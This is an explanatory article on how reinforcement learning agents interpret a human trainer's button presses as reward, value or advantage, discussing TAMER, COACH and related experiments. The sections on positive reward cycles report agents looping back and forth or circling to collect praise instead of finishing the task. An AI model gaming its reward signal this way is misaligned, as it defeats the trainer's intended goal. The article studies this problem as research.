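# How reinforcement learning agents interpret a human trainer's good and bad signals: as reward, as value or as advantage

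## The trainer's signal and the quantities of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numbers that score its behaviour. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces those numbers, such as a point for every line cleared in a computer game or a penalty when a robot falls over. A smaller line of research replaces the rule with a person, the trainer, who watches the agent act and presses one button for "good" and another for "bad". A learning algorithm then uses the presses to change the agent's behaviour. The approach suits people who cannot program and tasks that the trainer can judge but not perform. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, who may be unable to match the athlete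 but can still help by commenting.

To use a press, the algorithm needs an assumption about what it means. The trainer might be rewarding the agent for a step, rating the long-run consequences of an action, comparing the action with what the agent usually does, or marking it right or wrong. As Zhang and colleagues observe, designers have typically equated the feedback with some quantity from reinforcement learning theory, and each choice leads to a different algorithm. The two best known are TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which learns to predict the feedback and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, and COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats the feedback as a comparison of the action with the agent's current behaviour.

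### What the trainer sends

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives an early formal statement of the setting. An agent passes through a sequence of states and picks an action in each. A person who understands what counts as good performance watches and sends occasional positive and negative signals, which correlate with their assessment of the agent's recent actions. The agent must learn the best behaviour it can from these signals alone. Knox and Stone deliberately left out the environment's own reward so that the trainer would have full control over what the agent learns. In their experiments, people trained agents with two keys on a keyboard, without being told how the agents learned.

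*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) distinguishes two objectives. The trainer has a task objective, such as getting a robot to come when called, which the agent cannot access. The agent has a learning objective, which its designer defines in terms of the trainer's presses. Deciding what a press means determines the learning objective, so if that decision is wrong, the agent can optimize its learning objective perfectly and still do badly on the task.

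The presses give little help with the decision, partly because they come late. A person needs time to see what happened, judge it and move a finger. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. This hardly matters in a slow task. The agents that Knox and Stone's volunteers trained to play Tetris placed less than one piece per second, so a trainer could respond to each placement before the next. Their other task was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has the momentum to reach the top. The agent chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so the delay spans between one and five actions. The wheeled robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the delay spans roughly 6 to 24 decisions.

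One remedy is a fixed shift: the algorithm assigns each press to the action that the agent took a set number of steps earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues used six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applied a version of COACH to a task with much longer steps, reports success with a shift of a single step, just over one second. The right setting evidently depends on the task and the trainer. The alternative is to spread the press over several recent actions. Knox and Stone start from a probability density $f$ for the delay, with no probability below 0.2 seconds, and give each action a share of the press equal to the probability that the trainer was responding to it:

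$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here the action began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it. For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press arrives just as a 150-millisecond step ends, that step's action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

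Presses are also sparse, and silence is hard to interpret. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not make the agent play any better, so their silence meant something like "good enough". A trainer may also be silent because they looked away or have no opinion. Knox and Stone therefore skip the update when no press arrives, whereas other researchers have counted silence as a score of zero. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Cederborg and others in which the instructions alone changed what silence meant. The experimenters told trainers that the agent would take silence as approval, or as disapproval, and the agent had to interpret it the same way to perform well.

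Trainers' signals are also inconsistent. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same action earns less praise later, though they had not yet tested the idea. Feedback that changes with the learner's current behaviour is called policy-dependent feedback. Trainers also differ from one another. Some praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others punish mistakes and ignore correct actions. Experience with training pets can affect which style a person adopts, according to work by Loftin and others that Zhang and colleagues review. Overall, people tend to give more praise than punishment.

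Finally, a press on one of two buttons has a sign but no magnitude, so it can indicate whether to do more or less of something but not how much better or worse it was. Knox and Stone converted the two keys to 1 and −1, a mapping they call intuitive "though not infallible", and did not tell trainers about the numbers. Designers can recover some information about magnitude by adding up rapid presses, providing an extra button for strong praise, or replacing the buttons with a slider.

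### Reward, return, value and advantage

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. A state contains everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

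A reward is the number that the agent receives for one step. The agent's aim is a large total over time, and the return is that total, with later rewards counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward once for every step that separates it from the present. Only the reward for the agent's next step counts when γ = 0, while a reward counts the same whenever it comes when γ = 1.

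Two kinds of value follow from the return. The state value is the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy, and the action value is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over everything that may happen under policy π. Each value can also serve to calculate the other. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, and the action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes next:

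$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')]$$

The advantage is the difference between the two:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than what the agent does on average in that state. Because the comparison is not with the best available action, a mediocre action can have a large positive advantage if the agent usually does much worse.

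### A dog with three routes

A small example shows the differences, using a layout from a task in which MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain cells. Suppose the dog must choose one of three routes and follow it to the goal, where it receives a reward of 10. The route through the flower bed gives a reward of −6 on the first step and reaches the goal on the second. The short path avoids the bed and reaches the goal on the third step, and the long path does so on the fifth. All other steps give zero reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

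The immediate rewards for the three choices are −6, 0 and 0. The action values take the goal into account:

- Flower bed: −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3
- Short path: 0.9² × 10 = 8.1
- Long path: 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56

The dog makes no more decisions after it sets off, so these action values don't depend on its policy. The state value at the start does, because it is an average over the routes the dog tends to take. It is 3 for a dog that always crosses the flower bed and 8.1 for one that always takes the short path. If one of these dogs tries a new route, the advantage of that route is its value minus the value of the dog's usual route.

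| Route | Immediate reward | Action value | Advantage for a dog that always crosses the bed | Advantage for a dog that always takes the long path | Advantage for a dog that always takes the short path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower bed | −6 | 3 | 0 | −3.56 | −5.10 |
| Short path | 0 | 8.1 | +5.10 | +1.54 | 0 |
| Long path | 0 | 6.56 | +3.56 | 0 | −1.54 |

The long path has an immediate reward of 0 and an action value of 6.56. Its advantage is 6.56 − 3 = +3.56 for the dog that has been trampling the flowers, and 6.56 − 8.1 = −1.54 for the dog that already knows the short path. The advantage differs even though the path and everything that happens along it are the same for both dogs.

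Immediate reward cannot be used to tell the short path from the long one. Action values and advantages both rank the routes correctly, because within a given state they differ only by a constant. Only the zero point changes from one dog to the next.

### Two ways of learning from a number

An algorithm that has received a number can use it to improve a prediction. This is supervised regression. The algorithm keeps a model $\hat{H}(s,a)$ of the feedback $h$ that an action will receive, with adjustable weights $w$. After each example it computes the error, which is the feedback minus the prediction, and shifts the weights so as to shrink the square of that error:

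$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,[h - \hat{H}(s,a)]\,\nabla_w \hat{H}(s,a)$$

The step size α sets how far each example moves the model, and the gradient $\nabla_w$ is the direction of weight change that raises the prediction fastest. If the model stores one number per route, starting at 0, and α = 0.2, a run of "good" presses, each worth +1, moves the prediction for a route to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, approaching 1. If three presses in four are "good" and the fourth is "bad", the prediction settles around 0.5. Whether a press raises or lowers the prediction depends on the current prediction as well as on the press. If earlier bursts of praise have raised the prediction to 3, a single press of +1 lowers it to 2.6. Regression only produces predictions, so the designer has to add a rule for choosing actions, such as taking the one with the highest prediction.

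A policy gradient method skips the prediction and adjusts the policy itself. The policy has parameters θ, and the method moves them in the direction that raises the expected return. After each action it makes the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\psi$$

where ψ is an estimate of how good the action was. The gradient of the logarithm points towards parameters that make the action more probable. A positive ψ moves the policy that way, a negative ψ moves it the opposite way, and a ψ of zero leaves it alone. The logarithm is there to correct for habit. The agent takes its favourite actions often and would otherwise reinforce them simply by repetition; the gradient of $\log \pi$ equals the gradient of π divided by π, which gives rare actions a larger push each time they occur.

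The method can use either the action value or the advantage as ψ. More generally, MacGlashan and colleagues state that ψ must on average equal the action value minus some quantity that does not depend on the action. Subtracting this quantity does not change the average update, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and an equal push on every action therefore cancels out. Poole and Lee (2021) note in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that the subtraction makes learning steadier.

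Suppose a dog picks among the three routes at random, with one adjustable preference for each. Its state value is the average of 3, 8.1 and 6.56, or 5.89. If ψ is the action value, a walk through the flower bed counts as +3 and makes the next such walk more likely. The dog still learns to avoid the bed in the long run, because the preferences for the other two routes increase by more, but many updates along the way make the bed more likely. If ψ is the advantage, the bed counts as 3 − 5.89 = −2.89 and becomes less likely the first time the dog tries it.

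### Names for the same press

In the dog example, we calculated the values and advantages from given rewards. By contrast, MacGlashan and colleagues define learning from a human trainer as a problem in which the trainer's feedback replaces a stationary reward function, meaning one that stays the same throughout learning. The trainer has a target behaviour in mind and presses buttons to bring it about. If the trainer's standards shift, the presses need not follow any fixed table of rewards, and "the value of this action" has no exact meaning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Variance-Reduced Policy-Dependant Human Feedback*, Sow and Taylor (2021) explicitly conclude that words such as reward, value and advantage convey only an interpretation of the feedback.

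The literature uses terms for the trainer's signal loosely. Knox and Stone called it "reinforcement" in 2009, expressly to distinguish it from the environment's reward, and "human reward" in 2014. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023) describes the feedback in TAMER as a reward signal, while Zhang and colleagues class TAMER among the algorithms that read feedback as value. Both descriptions are defensible because at γ = 0 the return is just the immediate reward, so an action's reward equals its value. The label is therefore less informative than whether an algorithm adds the feedback up over time, compares it across actions or uses it to scale a change in the policy.

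### Where zero lies

A trainer with two buttons can report only whether a quantity is above or below zero. The trainer and the algorithm therefore need to use the same zero point, which depends on whether a press means reward, value or advantage.

If feedback is reward, a zero signal means that a step is neither good nor bad in itself. In the dog example, the trainer would press "bad" when the dog entered the flower bed, "good" when it reached the goal, and nothing while it walked along either path. The choice of zero matters because, in a task that ends at the goal, adding the same amount to every reward can change which behaviour is best. If the trainer adds 2 to the reward for every step, the dog receives the bonus three times on the short path and five times on the long path. With discounting, the values of the two paths rise to 13.52 and 14.75 respectively, so the long path becomes the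 better choice.

Action values are less sensitive in this respect. If the agent picks the action with the highest value, adding a constant to all of them doesn't change its choice, so Knox and Stone require only that a learned model rank actions as the trainer would. But a trainer with only two buttons can't express a full ranking of the three routes in the example. All three have positive values, so a trainer who reported the sign of the value would press "good" for every one, including the flower bed. The trainer must choose a cut-off to make the signal useful. With a cut-off at 5, the flower bed is bad and both paths are good, so the dog can't tell which path is better. With a cut-off at 7, only the short path is good, and the press in effect labels the correct action.

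The advantage has a natural zero point, which moves as the agent learns. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) shows from the definitions that the advantage, averaged over the actions the agent's policy would choose, is always zero. For the random dog, the three advantages are −2.89, +2.21 and +0.67, which cancel apart from rounding. As the dog improves, its average rises and the zero point rises with it, so the long path gets a "good" early in training and a "bad" later. Once the dog has learned the best policy, no action can have a positive advantage, so a trainer who stuck to this meaning would never press "good" again.

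Such a trainer also has to know what the dog would normally do. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that computing an exact advantage would require seeing the learner's policy directly, which in practice a person has to estimate from the actions observed so far.

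## Feedback read as reward to be added up over time

The most direct way to use a press is to treat it as the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises the expected return, which is a discounted sum of presses instead of programmed rewards. When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent simply takes the action with the highest expected feedback, as TAMER does. As γ rises towards 1, later presses count for more, and the approach differs more from TAMER.

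### Planning from praise

Any standard algorithm can do the learning. One of the best known is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of every action value. After action $a$ has taken the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$ and earned feedback $h$, it makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[h + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)]$$

This update differs from the regression update described earlier only in the term containing γ. That term adds the discounted value of the best action in the next state, so praise for one step also raises the estimates for the steps that led to it.

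Suppose the dog's trainer presses "good" when the dog reaches the goal, "bad" when it enters the flower bed, and neither button otherwise. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 1. After one walk along the short path, the last step has a value of 1. A second walk gives the step before it a value of 0.9, and a third gives the first step 0.81. By the same process, the long path reaches 0.66 and the flower bed −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. The dog now ranks the three routes correctly, although the trainer never compared them.

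A trainer can therefore convey the aim of a task and leave the route to the agent. Knox and Stone (2014) point out that many tasks with a goal need only a reward of 0 for the step that reaches it and −1 for every other step. The agent might then need less training, or find a better route than the trainer knows. It can also adapt when the environment changes. If a fence closes the short path through a garden, a dog that knows the layout can use the same rewards to work out that it should take the long one, while a dog that has learned only which actions earn praise must wait for new feedback.

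An early system of this kind was Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. Over five months, 254 members gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments, or about 12 each, from which it learned some users' preferences (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, *Cobot*, 2002). Its discount factor was only 0.7. Knox and Stone were the first to point out that similar projects also favoured near-term reward. Most of these projects used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas designers who program the reward themselves rarely go below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13 per cent of its value.

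### Positive reward cycles

A small calculation suggests a reason for it. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal. Finishing earns one "good", worth 1, and ends the episode, so no further reward can follow. The trainer praises every step towards the goal and ignores steps away from it. Instead of finishing, the agent can step back for 0, step forward for 1, and repeat this for ever. The return is

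$$0 + \gamma + 0 + \gamma^3 + 0 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This sum exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99 it is about 50, so the trainer would need to press "good" about 50 times at the goal to make finishing equally attractive. At γ = 1 the sum is infinite, so no number of presses would be enough.

Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit; it is also called a positive reward cycle. An agent caught in one is maximising its learning objective perfectly. The trainer's praise meant that the step forward was right, but the agent treats it as reward that would stop if it reached the goal.

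The trainer can break the cycle by punishing steps back, but only if they do so consistently. The table shows the return from the cycle when each "bad" counts as −1. Finishing is worth 1 in every case.

| γ | Trainer ignores steps back | Trainer punishes half of them | Trainer punishes all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 0.39 | −0.59 |
| 0.9 | 4.74 | 2.11 | −0.53 |
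| 0.99 | 49.75 | 24.62 | −0.50 |

If the trainer misses half the steps back, repeating the cycle still gives the agent a return of about 25 at γ = 0.99. A larger task has many more cycles, and the trainer would need to make sure that none of them gives a positive return.

This is unlikely because people praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone went back to the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. Measured by total feedback, 45 gave more praise than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised more than they punished even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

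Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, found the same tendency in a pilot study. Fourteen people judged recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, and the robot failed in half of them. On average they gave 2.65 positive presses for every negative one when the robot had a cute face, and 1.71 when it had a plainer one. The robot in a recording can't learn, so its progress doesn't explain the praise. The study mainly tested whether cuteness increases the bias, which remains unclear because the difference between the two faces narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061).

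### Six experiments on discounting and episodes

Knox and Stone ran six experiments to find out how much damage these cycles do. In the first, they took 19 models of trainers' recorded feedback from the Mountain Car sessions and let a reinforcement learning algorithm treat each model's predictions as rewards. The algorithm practised for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors. An episode ended when the car reached the hilltop or after 400 steps.

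At γ = 1, the car got the worst possible score under all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 under 18 of them. But the predicted feedback per episode went up, so the agents that collected the most praise did worst at the task. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each kept driving around roughly the same circuit until time ran out. However, the trainers had been teaching agents with γ = 0, and they might have given different feedback if they had seen the car circling.

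The second experiment removed this doubt by using live trainers. Workers recruited online taught a simulated robot to reach water in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 moves, at about 0.8 seconds each. The robot ran VI-TAMER, which learns a model $\hat{H}$ of the trainer's feedback as TAMER does, but then plans with it by value iteration. This method repeatedly recalculates the value of each cell from the values of the cells that the robot can reach from it:

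$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat{H}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The program swept through all 30 cells about 40 times during every move, which kept the robot's behaviour close to optimal under the current model. Any failure therefore came from the learning objective, not the planning.

Knox and Stone randomly assigned trainers to a discount factor (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after five arrivals at the water or 300 moves, and 42 trainers remained after exclusions. Success fell as γ rose. Compared with γ = 0, significantly fewer robots made all five arrivals at γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006), while the difference at γ = 0.7 could have been chance. They then searched the learned models for loops and found at least one with a positive total reward in 35 of the 42. Even among trainers who punished more than they praised, half had created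 such a loop.

The trainers adapted somewhat. At γ = 0 they all gave more praise than punishment, while at γ = 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment than praise. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But the trainers seldom adapted enough, and an interface that requires people to withhold praise is much less appealing.

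The third experiment made the task continuing instead of episodic, so it no longer ended at the goal. When the robot reached the water, the program treated this as a move back to the starting cell, so reward after the restart still counted towards the return. With 107 trainers, success was about the same at every discount factor below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time an agent successfully learned from live human reward while giving substantial weight to the distant future.

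### Why the remedies work and what they cost

A low discount factor stops the agent from cycling because later rounds add little to the return. In the back-and-forth example, finishing is the better choice for any γ below 0.618. Making the task continuing also helps, because finishing no longer cuts off future reward. Suppose the goal returns the agent to a start two steps away, and the trainer praises both steps. Repeatedly walking to the goal then earns a "good" on every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 at γ = 0.99, twice what the agent gets by moving back and forth.

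For the same reason, a trainer's general positivity does less harm in a continuing task. If the trainer's feedback is too high by a constant $c$ on every step, every value rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and the agent's preferences stay the same. In an episodic task, the same excess pushes the agent towards behaviour that makes the episode last longer.

Uneven praise can still cause trouble. Suppose a trainer praises only the last two steps of a 19-step course. For an agent one step from the goal, finishing and restarting the course is worth about 10.6 at γ = 0.99, while going back and forth is still worth about 50.

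With a low discount factor, the trainer can teach only what to do in each state, not the goal of the task. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this limitation on robots from the third experiment that had learned to reach the water reliably. First they started each robot from ten different cells off the best route. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten, and success was rarer at lower discount factors. Then they blocked the best route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 robots trained at γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. The first test is weaker evidence than the second, because robots trained at different discount factors may also have had different amounts of experience in those ten cells.

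The continuing task has a practical problem that did not appear in the small grid. A program can update every state between moves only if there are few states. In the fourth experiment, Knox and Stone gave some robots a planner that examined paths of up to 40 steps from the current cell, which updated nearby cells much more often than distant ones. In the continuing task at γ = 0.99, the average time to the first arrival rose from 93 moves to 272. Knox and Stone suspect that praise is again responsible. All values start at zero, and the feedback, which is mostly positive, raises the values of visited cells, so unvisited cells look worse and the robot stays where it is. With this planner, they found no significant difference between the continuing and episodic versions.

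The fifth experiment reused the 19 Mountain Car models but made the hilltop lead back to the start. This change helped at every discount factor (γ) from 0.3 upwards, and at 0.99 it shortened episodes by an average of 153 steps. Performance still declined steadily as γ rose above 0.7. The best average, at γ = 0.7, was only about eight steps better than at γ = 0, a difference that could be due to chance.

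A third possible remedy is to make all feedback negative. If every step brings negative reward, the agent ends the episode as soon as it can, which is the right behaviour when reaching the goal is the only way to end it. For the sixth experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water. Under purely negative feedback, an episodic agent would do best to head for the pit. People who trained agents at γ = 0.99 with full sweeps did better in the continuing version than in the episodic one on all three measures of success.

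Oddly, in the episodic version, more robots reached the water ten times with the short-range planner than with full sweeps. Knox and Stone explain that the short-range planner was less likely to find the positive cycles. An agent that is worse at maximising a wrong objective may therefore do the task better.

They recommended low discount factors for current applications and research on continuing tasks with high ones. The evidence comes from one small grid and one simulated car, but the calculation behind the advice applies to any task in which the agent can retrace its steps.

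### What trainers intend

A positive reward cycle is a problem only if the trainer did not want the agent to accumulate praise. Several studies have examined what trainers intend. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, and the robot used Q-learning with a discount factor of γ = 0.75. People gave feedback between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to show that the feedback was about it.

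All but one participant succeeded, so reading feedback as reward can work at a moderate discount factor. But they did not use the signal as Q-learning assumes. About 70 per cent of their feedback was positive, and most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, before Sophie had learned much. In interviews, some said they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped using punishment because Sophie showed no immediate response to it.

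Many participants also rewarded actions that had not happened yet. Fifteen of the 18 gave positive feedback on an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with the object, so they must have meant "use this next", although the instructions had described the messages as feedback. Q-learning credited each message to what Sophie had just done, so a reward meant for the next action could strengthen the wrong one.

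The participants also gave more feedback per action as training went on. They said in interviews that they had realised the feedback was helping. A stationary reward function would not change in this way.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared two hypotheses about teachers in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (2019). In the first, a teacher uses rewards and punishments as incentives and relies on the learner to maximise them. In the second, the teacher uses them to communicate and expects the learner to work out what they mean. As the title indicates, they favoured the second. An earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), had tested similar models with a virtual animal. In one experiment people judged isolated actions, and in the other they gave feedback while the animal learned. Responses in both experiments fit a model in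 which feedback comments on the action better than one in which the learner maximises reward.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that participants in the 2019 study failed to teach standard reinforcement learners to follow a trail through a nine-cell grid. The learners often discovered positive reward cycles, which are loops of actions that earn more reward than punishment. People had much less difficulty teaching a learner that took each signal as information about whether the action was correct.

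People also seem to treat punishment as communication when they think about its effect on others. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, as long as it communicated something. A learner that only maximised reward would have no reason to respond to a punishment that did it no harm.

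Chuang and colleagues looked for the kind of learner that people find easiest to teach. They recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to head for the door from every tile. It started on the tile next to the door, so the trainer first had to teach it to move away from the door and then to go back. Each dog had 40 steps to learn.

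With Q-learning dogs, the success rate was 47 to 51 per cent at γ = 0, about 47 per cent at γ = 0.1, 35 to 37 per cent at γ = 0.45 and 22 to 25 per cent at γ = 0.9. Showing trainers how each possible signal would change the dog's estimates did not significantly affect these rates. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume they can predict and control a learner's behaviour from one moment to the next.

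That conclusion depends partly on a theorem in their paper, according to which an ideal teacher who can see the learner's estimates would need the same number of steps on average whatever the discount factor. If so, the decline at high γ must come from the human teachers. But the ideal teacher can send a reward of any size, whereas the participants' slider ran from −1 to 1. This limit could explain some of the decline, since a dog with high γ may need a larger signal to overturn what it has learned.

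A short horizon is not sufficient either. Two other kinds of dog also ignored the future, and people succeeded with only 26 to 33 per cent of them. One kind added up all past feedback on an action and the other averaged it, so both were slow to unlearn an earlier lesson. The Q-learning dogs had a step size of 0.9, so they responded almost entirely to the latest signal.

### Judging a whole segment

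Recent theory keeps the idea of summed reward but no longer equates the press with the reward. Instead, the trainer watches a segment of behaviour and gives one verdict on it, which the algorithm treats as noisy evidence about the rewards inside. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, analyse this setting for large state spaces, building on work by Du and others in 2025 on tasks small enough to list every state. An episode has $H$ steps, divided into $m$ segments of equal length. The probability of a "good" is

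$$P(\text{good}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in \text{segment}} r(s_t,a_t)\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the rewards in a segment sum to zero, the trainer is equally likely to press either button. A higher sum makes "good" more likely. The algorithm estimates the hidden rewards $r$ from many button presses and plans to maximise the total reward.

This formulation also avoids giving the agent an incentive to put off finishing. Every episode lasts $H$ steps whatever the agent does, so a trainer who is equally generous about every segment adds the same amount to every policy's total.

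A single verdict reveals little about a long segment. Suppose the reward for a step can be at most 1. For a segment of two perfect steps, the probability of a "good" is 0.88, and it drops to 0.73 if one step is neutral. A few dozen verdicts are usually enough to show the difference. For ten perfect steps the probability is 0.99995, and with one neutral step it is 0.99988. In 10,000 verdicts on each, the trainer would press "bad" on average about once for the flawed segment and less than once for the perfect one.

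Liu and colleagues measure the cost as regret, the total reward that the agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. They prove that for any algorithm there is some task on which the expected regret over $K$ episodes grows at least in proportion to

$$e^{H r_{\max}/2m}\; d\,\sqrt{Km}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. The segment length, $H/m$, appears in the exponent.

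The exponential comes from the slope of σ, which shrinks roughly as $e^{-x}$ when the sum $x$ is large. As the curve flattens, a change in reward alters the verdict less, so the number of verdicts needed to detect a given difference grows as $e^{x}$. After a fixed number of verdicts, the smallest difference that the agent can detect grows as $e^{x/2}$. The agent keeps losing reward through differences that it can't yet detect, so regret grows at the same rate. With $r_{\max}$ = 1, the exponential factor is 2.7 for segments of two steps and 148 for segments of ten. Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret bound contains the same factor, and better algorithms can't remove it in the worst case.

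If the trainer can instead report the sum itself, with some noise, and the agent knows how its actions change the state, the lowest achievable regret is roughly proportional to $d\sqrt{HK}$, and segment length hardly matters. The exponential factor therefore comes from reducing the sum to one of two verdicts. It also describes a worst case, in which Liu and colleagues make nearly every segment very good, so that the trainer almost always presses the same button. A task in which the sums stay close to zero would be much easier to learn. In either case, the formula requires a trainer who judges a segment by adding up its steps, and the experiments on communication give reason to doubt that people do this.

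## Feedback read as the value of an action: TAMER

TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without summing feedback over time or planning ahead. Knox and Stone (2008) justify this myopic choice by assuming that the trainer has already considered each action's long-term implications. When a trainer sees the dog turn towards the flower bed and presses "bad", the feedback already reflects where the dog is heading, so the dog does not have to work out the consequences itself.

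### Why a press might already contain the future

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward can arrive long after the action that earned it, so the agent has to divide the credit among its earlier actions. Knox and Stone argued in 2009 that an attentive trainer removes this problem. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011) bases this claim on the premises that feedback is delayed only by the time the trainer needs to judge behaviour and respond, and that the trainer judges behaviour using a model of its long-term effects, which makes the feedback "fully informative" about the quality of recent actions.

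If both premises hold, a press is a label on a recent action, and predicting the labels is a supervised learning problem. This also requires the labels to come from a function $H(s,a)$ that is stable enough to learn. Given such a function, the agent only has to compare the values of $H$ for the actions available now. Planning with $H$ would be unnecessary because, as Knox and Stone put it, $H$ "already defines a policy".

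How far trainers look ahead depends on the task. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had people train an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once as it rolls. The trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their feedback usually came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin and was based on the result rather than a prediction of it.

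Nine trainers used a version of TAMER that treated all delays from about 0.2 to 4 seconds between an action and its feedback as equally likely, which gives just over half the credit to actions more than two seconds old. Eight others used a distribution from the 2009 paper that peaks at a fraction of a second and gives those actions only about 1 per cent. The first group's agents did better. TAMER can therefore learn from a trainer who waits to see an action's result, provided the result comes within a few seconds. Knox and Stone left tasks with longer delays, or behaviour the trainer cannot always see, to future work.

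Knox and Stone doubted from the start that $H$ would stay stable, because trainers' standards tend to rise as the agent improves. In 2008, they proposed a model that learns from each press as it comes and gives recent presses more weight. This helps only where the trainer gives new feedback. Suppose that early in training, when the dog usually tramples the flowers, the trainer praises it for taking the long path, and later praises it for taking the short one. Both paths have then earned a "good", so the model has no basis for ranking one above the other.

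With few presses and small steps, the predictions may never come close to the trainer's judgements, but they only have to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would:

$$\hat{H}(s,a_1) > \hat{H}(s,a_2) \iff H(s,a_1) > H(s,a_2)$$

The long and short paths fail this test, because the trainer applied a different standard to each.

### The algorithm

TAMER repeats four operations at every time step:

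1. It adds up any presses since the previous step to get the feedback $h$. If $h$ is zero, it leaves the model alone.
2. Otherwise, it compares $h$ with the feedback it predicted for the agent's recent actions and adjusts the model.
3. It reads the new state, predicts the feedback for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.
4. It adds this action to a short history and removes any that are too old to be the target of the next press.

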